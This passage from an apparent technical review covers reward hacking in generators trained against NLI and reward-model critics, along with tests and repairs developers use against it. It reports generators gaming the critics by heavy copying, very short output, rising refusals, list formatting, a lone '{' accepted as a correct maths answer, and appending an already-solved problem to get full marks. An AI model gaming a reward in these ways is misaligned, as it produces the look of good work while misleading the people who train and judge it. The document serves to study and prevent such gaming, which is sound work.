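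Most raters still found a problem with 39 of the 100 summaries from the weakly penalised generator, and 28 of these had a small invented detail such as a name, a number or a job title. The critic had accepted most of those summaries, so the reward didn't penalise the errors and reinforcement learning couldn't correct them. In one summary, the generator called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, a title the article didn't mention. Roit and colleagues suspect that the critic relied on facts learned in pretraining. Tests with altered news sources exposed this weakness in GPT models.

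### What limited the gaming

Smaller generators did worse. Under the same settings, T5 models with 770 million and 11 billion parameters hardly changed their average summary length, but one with 220 million began to write summaries half as long as the human ones. Roit and colleagues suggest that a larger model can better satisfy the reward while still writing a proper summary. They also point out that a larger generator is trained from a larger starting model, which gives uninformative summaries a lower probability and so makes the KL penalty a better guard against them. Pang and colleagues cite research on games and control problems in which more capable systems exploited a flawed reward more successfully. The two findings needn't conflict, because a more capable generator helps when it is difficult to score highly by doing the task well, but does harm when the flaw in the reward is difficult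 to exploit.

Eisenstein and colleagues used the same task with a 770-million-parameter generator and critics trained on ANLI. With each of five critics that had different pretraining seeds, summaries rapidly became shorter and fewer of them contained numbers. Leaving out numbers is another habit of SNLI's workers. Preference models differed in which output they ranked best, but these critics all rewarded the same changes, perhaps because claiming less is such a simple way to score well with any entailment classifier.

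Weaker optimisation gives a generator less opportunity to game the critic, but it also produces less improvement. When Pasunuru and Bansal used entailment as the only reward, alongside ordinary training on human summaries, the average entailment score rose only from 27.2% to 29.0%. Copying decreased, as the share of new four-word sequences rose from 8.8% to 10.3%. Using the human summary as the premise may have removed the most obvious exploit, because copying a sentence from the article would help only if that summary supported it.

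### Copying under a grounding reward

Later experiments with longer answers had worse results. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer questions from retrieved passages. The reward was the percentage of sentences that a version of the MiniCheck critic classified as supported by the passages. They counted a sentence as copied if at least half its words were in runs of five or more words taken verbatim from the passages.

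The danger was visible before training. In the starting generators' answers, the critic found their own sentences unsupported 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, on average, depending on the dataset. Human labels on one dataset agreed, with 12.2% of the generators' own sentences unsupported compared with 1.9% of copied ones. Let a be the support rate for a generator's own sentences, c the rate for copied sentences and ρ the proportion copied. The reward is then

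R = a + ρ × (c − a)

If the generator's own sentences earn an average reward of 85% and copied sentences earn 95%, increasing the copied proportion from 40% to 70% raises the overall reward from 89% to 92%, although the generator's own sentences are no more reliable than before.

The table gives results for Qwen3.5-9B, a generator with nine billion parameters, on one of the datasets. An empty sentence is one that the critic would accept given only the question. Exact match measures how many of the expected short answers appear in the text.

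| Measure | Before training | Reward only | Reward and KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward (%) | 87.1 | 98.9 | 92.3 |
| Words copied (%) | 38.8 | 72.8 | 39.2 |
| Length (words) | 73.5 | 13.7 | 60.0 |
| Empty sentences (%) | 21.5 | 18.1 | 28.5 |
| Refusals to answer (%) | 6.1 | 0.0 | 14.7 |
| Exact match (%) | 45.5 | 27.6 | 41.8 |

When trained on the reward alone, the generator ended up writing little more than one copied sentence, and its number of correct answers fell by well over a third. The KL penalty held copying at its starting level, but answers became shorter and less informative, and refusals more than doubled. A direct penalty on copying also replaced copying with other failures, mostly refusals.

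The generator learned to copy, as the overlap cue and the trigger experiments had suggested it would. But according to the human labels, copied sentences really are better supported, so even a perfect critic would have rewarded them, as it would have rewarded short summaries. The critic's reliance on overlap may therefore not be why the generator learned to copy.

The exploit also depended on the generator. Pham and colleagues trained four generators with the same critic, questions and KL penalty, and measured them on five datasets. These are the averages before and after training:

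| Generator | Words copied (%) | Refusals (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 28.1 → 27.2 | 4.9 → 23.3 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 29.8 → 22.7 | 5.3 → 43.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.0 → 41.3 | 4.7 → 4.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.3 → 49.4 | 4.3 → 3.2 |

After training, the two Qwen models refused more questions, while the two Llama models copied more. The amplification formula would lead us to expect the Llama result, because those models already copied more before training. But all four models refused about equally often before training, so starting frequency can't explain why refusals rose only in the Qwen models. Each figure after training comes from a single run, so some of the difference may be chance.

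How often a generator copies before optimisation may also help explain why Roit and colleagues saw so little copying. Their generator had learned from XSum to rephrase nearly everything, so it was extremely unlikely to copy long passages at first. The generators in the later study already took between about 28% and 40% of their words from the passages. The tasks also differ because a one-sentence summary can't dilute an unsupported statement with copied ones.

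Higher rewards did not lead to better answers overall. Averaged over four generators and five datasets, training with the KL penalty raised the reward from 83.5% to 92.7%, yet two language models that compared whole answers preferred the trained generator's answers only about 44% of the time. Such judges have biases, but the fall in exact match also suggests that the answers did not improve.

### Exploits with no counterpart in the training cues

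The clearest example of an exploit with no warning sign in the critic's training labels comes from preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant against reward models and found that the proportion of replies formatted as lists rose to roughly 50%. In the preference data, the proportion was about 8% for both preferred and rejected replies, so anyone who compared those two figures would have ruled out lists as a cue.

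By the formula, going from 8% to 50% requires a score advantage of only 2.4 times β, so the critic's preference for lists may have been quite small. It could have come from pretraining, or from a cue that shows up only in combination with others. For instance, lists might be preferred for some kinds of question and not for others, which would leave the overall proportions equal. Other exploits were easier to predict from the data, at least in direction if not in size. The data for summaries of Reddit posts slightly favoured longer and more copied summaries, and training doubled both the summaries' length and the longest stretch of text they shared with the post.

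Other exploits depend on how the reward is calculated from the classifier's outputs. Chen and colleagues, whose reward accepts a claim if any one cited passage supports it, limit how much the generator may retrieve. Otherwise, the generator could get unsupported claims accepted by citing many passages for each one, relying on the classifier's ordinary errors rather than any particular cue. If the classifier wrongly accepted an irrelevant passage 5% of the time, independently for each passage, ten citations would get an unsupported claim accepted about 40% of the time.

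The score in *Self-Correcting RAG* has a similar weakness. The system scores every sentence in an answer against each piece of evidence and keeps only the highest score. A sentence that contradicts one piece of evidence therefore avoids the penalty if another piece is irrelevant to it, because a neutral pair scores higher than a contradiction. A search for high-scoring answers could favour such sentences even if the NLI classifier labelled every pair correctly. A developer could discover this by reading the formula, without looking at any training data.

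Critics that write out their reasoning before giving a score can choose the right answer for unsound reasons. *R-Align* (2026) measures how often this happens, using another language model to judge the reasoning. Across three benchmarks, the rate was between 37% and 62% for one critic and between 20% and 40% for another. The paper suggests that a generator could amplify whatever misleading cues led to those choices, although the rates don't show this. *Debate as Reward* (Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues, 2026) reports that a generator in training learned to exploit a language-model judge's own ability to write text, which no one could have predicted from a list of surface cues.

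## Tests to run on a classifier before using it as a critic

Inspecting a critic's training data reveals only some of what a generator may exploit, so a developer also has to test the critic itself.

Suppose a developer wants to train a generator to summarise reports of clinical trials, using an NLI classifier trained on MultiNLI as the critic. The reward is each summary sentence's best entailment score, averaged over the summary, as in the earlier formula. The developer has a few hundred reports, the untrained generator's summaries of them, and people who can judge whether a report supports a summary. The table lists five tests, roughly in order of how much work they take.

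| Test | Input | Result that should worry the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial scorers | The generator's summaries, with human ratings | Scores follow length, copying or perplexity even among summaries with the same rating |
| Hard examples | The summaries that trivial scorers misjudge | Accuracy close to guessing, or below it |
| Edits | Summaries and altered copies with known labels | Scores change after harmless edits, or hardly change after harmful ones |
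| Missing patterns | Empty, very short, very long and repetitive text | Scores as high as those of ordinary summaries |
| Pilot run | The generator, the critic and human judges | The critic's scores rise but human ratings don't |

### Comparing the critic with trivial scorers

The developer first scores about 300 summaries with the critic and with three measures that don't test whether a summary is true: length, density and perplexity. The summaries should come from the generator the developer plans to train, because a critic's correlation with length can change sign from one dataset to another, as it did for the dialogue critic USL-H.

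Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, combine several such features by adding up the squared correlations between the reward r and each feature φⱼ:

total = Σⱼ corr(r, φⱼ)²

A developer can test a finished critic by squaring the correlations of its scores with density (a measure of copying), length and perplexity, then adding the squares. Correlations of 0.5 with density, −0.3 with length and 0.1 with perplexity give a total of 0.35. Without squaring, a preference for copying could cancel out a preference for short text. The same total has also been used as a penalty when training a reward model.

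A high total doesn't prove that the critic uses a shortcut, because copied text really is better supported on average. The developer can allow for this by calculating the correlation that remains when the human rating is held constant. If F is the critic's score, S the feature and H the human rating, this partial correlation is

(r_FS − r_FH × r_SH) / √[(1 − r_FH²)(1 − r_SH²)]

where r_FS is the correlation between F and S, and so on. It would be about zero if the critic's scores followed copying only because faithful summaries copy more. For DAE, whose scores had a correlation of 0.76 with density, it is 0.72. Noisy ratings push the result up, so each summary needs several raters.

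This comparison can find only the features that someone thought to measure. It also can't show that changing a feature would change the score.

### Accuracy where the trivial scorers fail

Next, the developer trains a small model to predict the human ratings from the trivial measures alone, then checks the critic's accuracy on the summaries that the small model gets wrong. Ramprasad and Wallace counted a summary as hard only if their small model was wrong and its confidence was not in the lowest 20%. Without the confidence condition, the small model's predictions for many of the "hard" summaries would have been close to random guesses.

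In the trial example, the hard summaries would include accurate ones that reword the report and false ones that reuse its wording, such as a sentence that attributes the placebo group's result to the drug. A critic that treated copied wording as a sign of accuracy would reject the first kind and accept the second, so the developer should calculate accuracy separately for each.

Accuracy below chance is especially worrying because it suggests that some feature of the wrong answers raises their scores. *DynaCF* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) tested reward models on RM-Bench, a benchmark on which guessing would score 50%. An ordinary reward model built on the language model Qwen3-4B scored 91.3% on the easy part and 41.3% on the hard part, where superficial cues are a poor guide. Its overall score of 69.0% does not show this gap.

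The hard group may be small. If it contains 30 of the 300 summaries, the critic's accuracy on it has a margin of error of up to 18 points. Wrong human ratings also tend to end up in this group, so someone should recheck all the ratings in it.

### Counterfactual edits

Editing part of a summary can show what changes the critic's score, because the report and the rest of the summary stay the same. The developer needs some edits that change a cue but not the correct label, and others that change the correct label but not the cue. The first kind isn't enough on its own, because a critic that ignored negation entirely would pass every test that adds or removes a negation without changing the correct label.

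*Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020) groups such examples into *contrast sets*, in which each example differs only slightly from an original and has its own correct label. A model is consistent on a set only if it labels every example correctly. Suppose that a trial report says the drug reduced pain but did not reduce mortality, and that the critic accepts any sentence that scores above 0.5. The scores in this example are invented.

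| Summary sentence | Supported? | Score | Critic's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug did not reduce mortality. | yes | 0.62 | correct |
| The drug failed to reduce mortality. | yes | 0.91 | correct |
| The drug did not reduce pain. | no | 0.08 | correct |
| The drug reduced mortality. | no | 0.58 | wrong |

The critic's accuracy is 75%, but it fails the set. It also scores the true sentence with "did not" only 0.04 higher than the false claim about mortality. Consistency is a strict standard, since a critic with an independent 90% chance of getting each example right would pass only 66% of four-example sets.

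In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), people revised either the premise or the hypothesis of SNLI pairs so that a different label became correct. A classifier trained on 500,000 ordinary SNLI pairs got 90.4% on the original pairs, 74.3% on pairs with a revised hypothesis and 54.3% on pairs with a revised premise.

The classifier probably did worse on revised premises because the hypothesis stayed the same and kept its cues for the old label. When people revised the hypothesis, they could replace those cues with cues for the new label. But the classifier was not relying on the hypothesis alone. If it had been, it would have kept its original prediction on every pair with a revised premise and been right on fewer than 10% of them.

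For a critic, the matching test is to change the report and keep the summary. The developer could swap the drug and placebo results in the report, which should reverse the scores of summaries about them. Ramprasad and Wallace's altered-source experiment was a test of this kind. Their GPT model scored an unsupported summary above a supported one in 0.2% of cases with real Wikipedia articles and in 3.1% with altered ones. Such errors are still rare, but a user who checks only reports of well-established facts would miss the increase.

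CheckList, a method that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*, helps developers think of more edits. It combines a list of language abilities, such as handling negation, with three types of test, which *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) describes. These would be examples for the trial critic:

- A minimum functionality test checks one ability on simple cases. If a report says that 30 patients took part, the critic should reject a summary that says 300 did.
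- An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the result. Replacing the drug's name with another throughout the report and the summary should leave the score about the same.
- A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the result in a known direction. Adding an unsupported side effect to the summary should lower the score.

In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people who used CheckList wrote twice as many tests and found almost three times as many bugs as people without it. A team responsible for a commercial sentiment classifier also found new bugs, although it had already tested the model extensively. Neither study measured whether a generator would exploit the bugs.

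### How far harmless edits move the score

*DynaCF* provides a way to combine the results of several harmless edits into one number. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the *margin* is the difference between the critic's scores:

m = R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)

Each edit k changes something superficial about the preferred answer, such as its formatting, length or tone, and produces a new margin mₖ. The *margin change* is |m − mₖ|. A *preference flip* occurs if mₖ is below zero, which means that the rejected answer now scores higher. The sensitivity score is

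s = average margin change + μ × share of edits that cause a flip

where μ sets how heavily flips count.

For example, suppose the critic gives a faithful trial summary 0.90 and an unfaithful one 0.60, so the margin is 0.30. The developer tries three edits on the faithful summary:

| Edit | New score | New margin | Margin change | Flip? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrase a copied sentence | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | no |
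| Change "failed to reduce" to "did not reduce" | 0.45 | −0.15 | 0.45 | yes |
| Delete "In this study" | 0.88 | 0.28 | 0.02 | no |

The average margin change is 0.22 and a third of the edits cause a flip, so with μ = 0.5 the sensitivity is 0.39. This number depends on the critic's scale, so it is useful to compare it with the original margin. Here, one harmless change of wording affects the critic's output more than the difference between a faithful summary and an unfaithful one.

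Liu and colleagues designed the measure for training reward models, so a developer testing a critic should adapt it. The developer should record whether each edit raises or lowers the score, which the absolute value hides, because the direction shows what wording a generator would move towards. In the example, the generator could raise its score by writing "failed to" instead of "did not", which is harmless, or by copying more. Liu and colleagues edit only preferred answers, but a developer should also edit unfaithful summaries, because an inflated score does the most harm there.

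The edits themselves need checking. For ordinary text, Liu and colleagues keep an edited answer if it shares at least 55% of its tokens with the original. For mathematics and code, they require more overlap, and the edit must keep every number. A 30-word summary that lost "not" would easily pass the 55% check, so people should read any edits that involve negation.

### Patterns missing from the training data

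This test checks how the critic scores summaries outside the range of its training data. The developer finds the extremes in that data, such as the shortest and longest hypotheses and the highest proportion of repeated phrases, then writes or generates summaries beyond those limits and uses the critic to score them against real reports. The test summaries should include an empty summary, a single word, one true sentence repeated many times, the entire report and a string of random words.

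Some of the results follow from the reward formula. Repeating a well-supported sentence raises the average, as adding a copied sentence did in the example from Laban and colleagues. For an empty summary, the formula divides by zero, so the generator receives whatever reward the programmer chose for that case.

High accuracy on ordinary text does little to show that a classifier will reject worthless text. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried 14 kinds of worthless answer on seven language models that judge answers to maths problems. One judge was 97.9% accurate on a generator's ordinary answers but accepted a lone "{" as correct on 63% of problems. Another, xVerify, accepted each of the 14 on at most 0.4% of problems.

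A bad pattern can be a warning sign even if it scores no higher than good text. BLEURT gave very repetitive translations about the same scores as others, yet repetition still spread during Pang and colleagues' training runs. High scores for very short text may be correct, as they arguably were for the two-token summaries in the same paper. In that case, the developer needs to add a reward for covering the main findings.

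These probes cover only patterns that someone can think of. A generator can find others by producing thousands of summaries and keeping those the classifier scores highest, so the last test runs that search.

### A pilot run

Best-of-n selection is an easy first pilot because it requires no training. For each of 100 reports, the developer samples 64 summaries and takes the one that the critic scores highest. People then compare that summary with a random one from the same 64, without knowing which is which. If they don't clearly prefer the critic's choice, the developer can't trust the critic's highest scores, even if its scores agree with people's judgments on average. Those highest scores matter because optimisation pushes the generator towards the texts that receive them.

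The developer then briefly runs reinforcement learning with the planned reward and KL penalty. People should rate outputs from several points in the run, because early improvement may not last. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), training on a learned reward typically improves quality by human standards for a while and then often makes it worse, even as the reward keeps rising.

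Human ratings are slow, so researchers often use a second critic. In this paper's set-up, a large "gold" reward model labels the training data for a smaller one and later judges the generator's output. The gold model is correct by definition, but a developer's second critic can make mistakes. Five entailment critics with different pretraining seeds all rewarded shorter summaries with fewer numbers, so a second NLI classifier could easily approve the same bad summaries. A better check would be a critic that is trained on different data and measures something else, such as coverage of the main findings. People should still read a sample of the summaries.

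*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a way to detect when gaming starts. It planted known biases in judges that score answers against a list of criteria, then tracked the average gap between the biased and unbiased judges' scores, and how common the shortcut was among high-scoring outputs. The paper dates the start of gaming to the first training step where both measures pass their thresholds. It repeats this for 12 pairs of thresholds and uses the most common step, so the result depends less on any one choice of thresholds.

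A pilot can also be too short. *ScalePRM* (2025) trained a generator against three critics of maths solutions, with no rules on answer format. With two of the critics, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps. With the third, training went smoothly until step 400 and then collapsed, so that critic would have passed a 100-step pilot. In one exploit, the generator failed to solve the problem, then added a different problem that was already solved and received full marks for it. Few people would have thought to test for that exploit by hand.

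Testing the generator during the run might give some warning. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) probed saved versions of a generator for signs that it had learned what the flawed reward favours. The probe results rose about 40 steps before the generator's rate of gaming the reward did. This warning is useful for stopping a run in time, but a pilot that ended at step 100 would still have missed a collapse at step 400.

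### Ranking the suspected cues

The tests may find more cues than a developer can investigate, so the method below ranks them. It is inferred from the amplification formula, and nobody has tested it in this exact form on summaries. It uses two numbers for each cue: δ, the average increase in score from adding the cue without changing the content, and p, the share of the untrained generator's outputs that already contain the cue.

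Outputs with the cue score (1 − p)δ above the average for all outputs, because the average already includes them. Training also encounters the cue in only a share p of outputs. Multiplying these gives a rough measure of how strongly the cue is reinforced at the start:

early pull = p(1 − p)δ

The amplification formula gives the share of outputs that would contain the cue if training reached its theoretical optimum. The values of p and δ in this table are invented, and β is 0.1.

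| Cue | p (%) | δ | Early pull × 1,000 | Share at the optimum (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies ten or more words in a row | 30 | 0.10 | 21 | 54 |
| Mentions no negative result | 40 | 0.05 | 12 | 52 |
| Has fewer than five words | 0.5 | 0.60 | 3 | 67 |
| Contains "the document discusses" | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 0.04 |

Copying would spread first because it is already common. Very short summaries are rare at first but would eventually become more common than copying, so the developer should look at both columns. The stock phrase adds more to the score than copying does, but this generator almost never writes it, though a different generator might.

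The developer can't cut a summary to four words and hold its content constant. For cues like this, δ has to be the plain difference in score, and people have to judge whether the short summaries deserve that difference. The ranking also ignores how easily the generator can learn a pattern. In the Sudoku experiment, the pattern of ending a grid with 7 spread much further than the formula predicts because it was much easier to learn than solving the puzzle.

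### Whether such tests predict gaming

Benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to how well a reward model will work in training, though developers often choose reward models by it. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the generator trained on it, and reward models with similar accuracy produced generators of different quality.

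*RewardBench 2* (2025) reports benchmark scores from 55.5 to 68.5 for eight strong reward models that were well matched to the generator. After training with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the generators scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best generator. The correlation between benchmark score and result works out at about −0.2 for PPO and 0.35 for best-of-n selection. With only eight models, neither differs reliably from zero. The benchmark could not rank these strong models, though a benchmark may still help to screen out bad ones.

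In theory, accuracy should matter more for selection than for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can do worse than a less accurate one in reinforcement learning. Selection uses only the ranking, while training also depends on how much the scores differ. If the differences are tiny, the generator has little to learn from, even when the ranking is perfect.

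Tests that look for specific flaws do better, at least when they take the generator into account. For each worthless pattern, Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the untrained generator produced it, how often the judge accepted it, and the number of responses per training step. They called the result *exposure*. With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 4% of outputs and is accepted half the time is rewarded about five times per step.

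In 12 of their 36 main training runs, the generator learned to exploit at least one pattern. The table shows how often each measure, taken before training, correctly predicted which pattern the generator would exploit first.

| Measure | Correct predictions (of 12) |
|---|---|
| How often the generator produces the pattern | 2 |
| How often the judge accepts it | 6 |
| Exposure | 12 |

Exposure also predicted the winning pattern in all six further runs designed so that frequency alone or acceptance alone would predict the wrong one. In four other runs, the researchers blocked one pattern by rule, and exposure predicted three of the four winners. In the run where it failed, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, only slightly above its 26% acceptance rate for all the generator's outputs. The early pull corrects for this by subtracting the average.

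In several runs, an exploit that the judge accepted more often later replaced the first one, much as very short summaries overtake copying in the invented example.

The main weakness of this evidence is that Lyu and colleagues planted the patterns. The original generator produced them in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so they fine-tuned it to produce them more often. In three control runs without planted patterns, no exploitation occurred within 300 steps. They also used only one small generator and only maths problems. Exploitation occurred only when the problems were hard enough that honest answers seldom earned a reward.

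In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained models to write code in settings with known loopholes and recorded the step at which at least half of the outputs exploited one. Models that exploited a loophole more often before training did not always reach that point sooner. The order of the problems, the learning rate, the number of attempts per problem and chance all affected the timing.

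The two findings are compatible because Lyu and colleagues compared patterns within the same run, under the same settings, while Deng and colleagues compared runs with different models and settings. A developer can therefore have some confidence in a ranking of cues for a planned run, but much less in a forecast of when gaming will start. The time that planted biases in judges took to appear also varied widely with the type of bias. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on flawed reward checks, reports that a Llama model resisted gaming even after priming, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

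Pilot runs can help with timing. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters and used it to predict eight training set-ups for a model with 4 billion. Its median error was 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of each set-up. But the simulator sorts outputs into correct, exploiting and other, so it needs a reliable detector for the exploit and can't predict one that nobody has identified.

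None of these prediction studies used an NLI classifier to reward summaries or answers. The grounding experiment by Pham and colleagues comes closer, with mixed results. The cue ranking would have put copying near the top, and copying did come to dominate when they trained Qwen3.5-9B without a KL penalty. With the penalty, refusals rose instead, so a developer watching only the top-ranked cue would have missed the change.

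## Removing a shortcut, and what the generator exploits next

If a cue in the training data causes an exploit, a generator trained against a critic that no longer relies on that cue should not develop the exploit. Repairing a critic can therefore test how well the cue explains the exploit, but only if someone then trains a generator against the repaired critic, or at least uses the critic to select the generator's outputs. Many studies report only the critic's scores on fixed examples.

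### Deleting and rebalancing examples

The simplest fix is to delete examples that contain the cue, but Gururangan and colleagues warn that this can create a new cue. If a developer deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains only in entailed and neutral hypotheses, and a classifier can learn that "no" rules out contradiction. In a critic of medical summaries, the new cue could be worse than the original because it could raise the scores of false reassurances such as "There were no side effects."

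A more careful developer would delete only some of the contradictions. In the PMI example, deleting 2,550 of the word's 2,700 contradictions would leave 150 examples of each label, so the word alone would no longer predict the label. But this discards 85% of the examples with that word and changes the label balance of every other word in the deleted sentences.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to balance preference data so that longer answers no longer win more often. When Singhal and colleagues (2024) balanced WebGPT, a set of human choices between answers to questions, the correlation between a reward model's scores and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5% to 52.6%, which is close to guessing. When Bu and colleagues (2025) did the same, accuracy fell by only 3.2 points. They then trained a generator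 with reinforcement learning. Its average answer shrank from 198 tokens to 125, and GPT-4o judged the answers worse more often than better. Balancing had stopped the generator from writing longer answers, but its answers became too short.

### Adding counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues added examples instead of deleting them. They took preference pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon, and had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer. They then fine-tuned their four reward models on 500 to 1,000 examples per feature. The table shows the average changes in percentage points.

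| Feature | Change in preference for the version with more of it | Change in disagreement with people | 95% interval for the change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |

Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, hardly changed. Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon were clearly larger than chance would produce. The reward models' preferences for structure and sycophancy were already no stronger than people's, so reducing them did not help.

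The new pairs make such overcorrection likely because the answer with the added feature always loses. The feature then becomes a cue for rejection, much as "no" would become a cue against contradiction. Adding pairs in which a good answer with the feature wins would counteract this.

A combined repair for length, jargon and vagueness, with 500 new pairs for each, also worked. The preference for longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, still above the 33.7% for people, and the preference for vaguer answers fell from about 61% to 38.5%. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not train a generator on any of the repaired models, so we don't know whether these changes would have prevented an exploit.

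Other forms of augmentation have passed that test. RRM (Tianqi Liu and colleagues, 2025) creates new pairs with answers taken from other prompts, which targets every feature unrelated to the prompt without anyone having to name the cues first. Lamparth and colleagues report that, after a correction for length, a generator trained on preferences from the repaired reward model won 52.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a set of general instructions, compared with 33.5% when an ordinary reward model was used. The answers also became shorter. The result comes from one family of generator and has no uncertainty estimate.

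### Training with a model of the cue

Developers can also keep the data and change how the critic learns from them. One method, reweighting, uses a second model that sees only the cue:

1. Train the cue-only model, such as a hypothesis-only classifier.
2. For each training example, record the probability p that this model gives the correct label.
3. Train the main classifier on the full input, with less weight on examples where p is high.

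A common weight is 1 − p. In the PMI example, a cue-only model that had learned the word's counts would give contradiction a probability of 0.9 and the other labels 0.05 each. The 2,700 contradictions would then count as 270 examples, and the 150 examples of each other label as 142.5. Contradictions would still make up 49% of the total, so the weighting would weaken the cue but not remove it.

A weight of 1/p would balance the labels exactly, since each label would count as 3,000 examples. However, each exception would then count 18 times as much as a typical contradiction, and labelling mistakes tend to be concentrated among the exceptions.

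In another method, called a *product of experts*, the cue-only model supplies part of each prediction during training. For each label, the method multiplies the main model's probability by the cue-only model's, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Training adjusts the main model until these combined probabilities fit the data. The developer then discards the cue-only model.

In the earlier pair, one word favours contradiction by 18 to 1 and everything else favours entailment by 6 to 1. The cue-only model supplies the factor of 18, so the main model only has to learn the 6 to 1 from the other evidence. Used alone, the main model gives entailment a probability of 86%, which is correct for text in which the word is equally common under both labels. The two models divide the evidence this cleanly only if the cue and the other evidence are independent within each label and the cue-only model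 has learned nothing useful about the real task.

Shen and colleagues (2023) used a product of experts to build a reward model. According to Lamparth and colleagues' summary, a small second model absorbed the preference for length, and the researchers removed that model before reinforcement learning. Human judges preferred the resulting generator's answers to those of an ordinarily trained one 57.5% of the time, counting ties as half, and the answers were shorter. Removing a critic's reliance on length can therefore reduce the generator's exploitation of it and improve the text.

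### Gradient reversal

Gradient reversal tries to remove information about the cue from the critic's internal calculations. Durmus and colleagues used it to make a faithfulness critic ignore density, the measure of copying. They trained the critic on FactCC's automatically generated data as follows:

1. An encoder, here the pretrained language model Electra, turns the article and summary into a list of numbers.
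2. One small predictor uses these numbers to judge whether the summary is faithful. Another uses them to estimate its density.
3. Training improves both predictors in the usual way.
4. The encoder also changes to help the faithfulness predictor, but the program reverses the sign of the density predictor's gradient before it reaches the encoder. The encoder therefore changes in the direction that makes density harder to estimate.

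The encoder is trained to reduce L_f − λL_d, where L_f and L_d are the errors of the two predictors. Durmus and colleagues raised λ gradually from 0 to 1 so that the encoder could start learning the task before the reversal took full effect.

The original FactCC and DAE ranked about 80% of all pairs of summarisation systems in the same order as people did, but only about 38% of the pairs of abstractive, faithful systems. The table gives the corresponding percentages for two new critics.

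| Critic | All pairs | Pairs of abstractive, faithful systems |
|---|---|---|
| FactCC retrained with Electra | 77.9 | 27.7 |
| The same, with gradient reversal | 85.3 | 59.2 |

The two critics had the same architecture and training data, so comparing them isolates the effect of the reversal. The reversal added 31.5 points on the abstractive, faithful systems, where copying doesn't help, and also improved the ranking of all systems. The repaired critic's correlation with density was 0.28, compared with 0.59 for the original FactCC. The comparison is much better evidence than the correlations alone that reliance on copying caused many of the ranking errors.

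The experiment covers only 16 systems, and 59.2% isn't far above guessing. Durmus and colleagues also did not optimise a generator against the repaired critic. Density measures only the length of copied stretches, so the critic might still overrate summaries that rearrange the article's words into false statements. A generator that could no longer raise its score by copying whole sentences might then produce such summaries instead.

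### Several cues at once

Ye and colleagues try to remove several cues together with a method called PRISM. It adds two terms to the usual training of a reward model. One penalises the sum of squared correlations between the scores and the cues, the same total that a developer can use to test a finished critic. The other depends on a number K, which is close to 1 if the two answers in a pair have similar cues and close to 0 if they differ greatly. If Δ is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, the error for the pair changes from

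−ln σ(Δ) to −ln σ(Δ − λ₁K)

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). Pairs that length or tone cannot separate now need a larger difference in score to reach the same error, so they have more influence on training. The effect is small, because λ₁ never exceeds 0.1 and the extra influence can't exceed about 10%. The correlation penalty probably does most of the work.

The cues include length, vocabulary variety, and GPT-4o's scores for sycophancy, creativity and helpfulness. Helpfulness is an odd choice, since a reward model for an assistant is supposed to measure it.

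On the benchmark RM-Bench, PRISM's scores had almost no correlation with length, tone or sycophancy, but style evidently still led it to wrong answers. Its overall accuracy was 71.0%, slightly above the 70.1% of the best of 12 other reward models. On the hard part, where style favours the wrong answer, its accuracy was 46.9%, which is below chance and below the 53.0% of the best other model.

Ye and colleagues also tested PRISM on generators. They used it to pick the best of eight answers and to label pairs for direct preference optimisation, which trains a generator on preferences without a separate reinforcement learning stage. In both uses, PRISM gave higher win rates on AlpacaEval 2 than an ordinary reward model or two earlier repairs, including RRM. They recorded the answers' length, but not whether the answers had become more sycophantic or changed in other ways.

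### Correlations across prompts and within them

A critic's scores can be uncorrelated with length overall and still depend on length among answers to the same question. Suppose one question has answers of 50 and 100 words with scores of 2 and 1, and another has answers of 150 and 200 words with scores of 2.5 and 1.5. The correlation between length and score across all four answers is zero, but the shorter answer scores higher on both questions. This matters because a generator's answer competes only with other answers to the same question.

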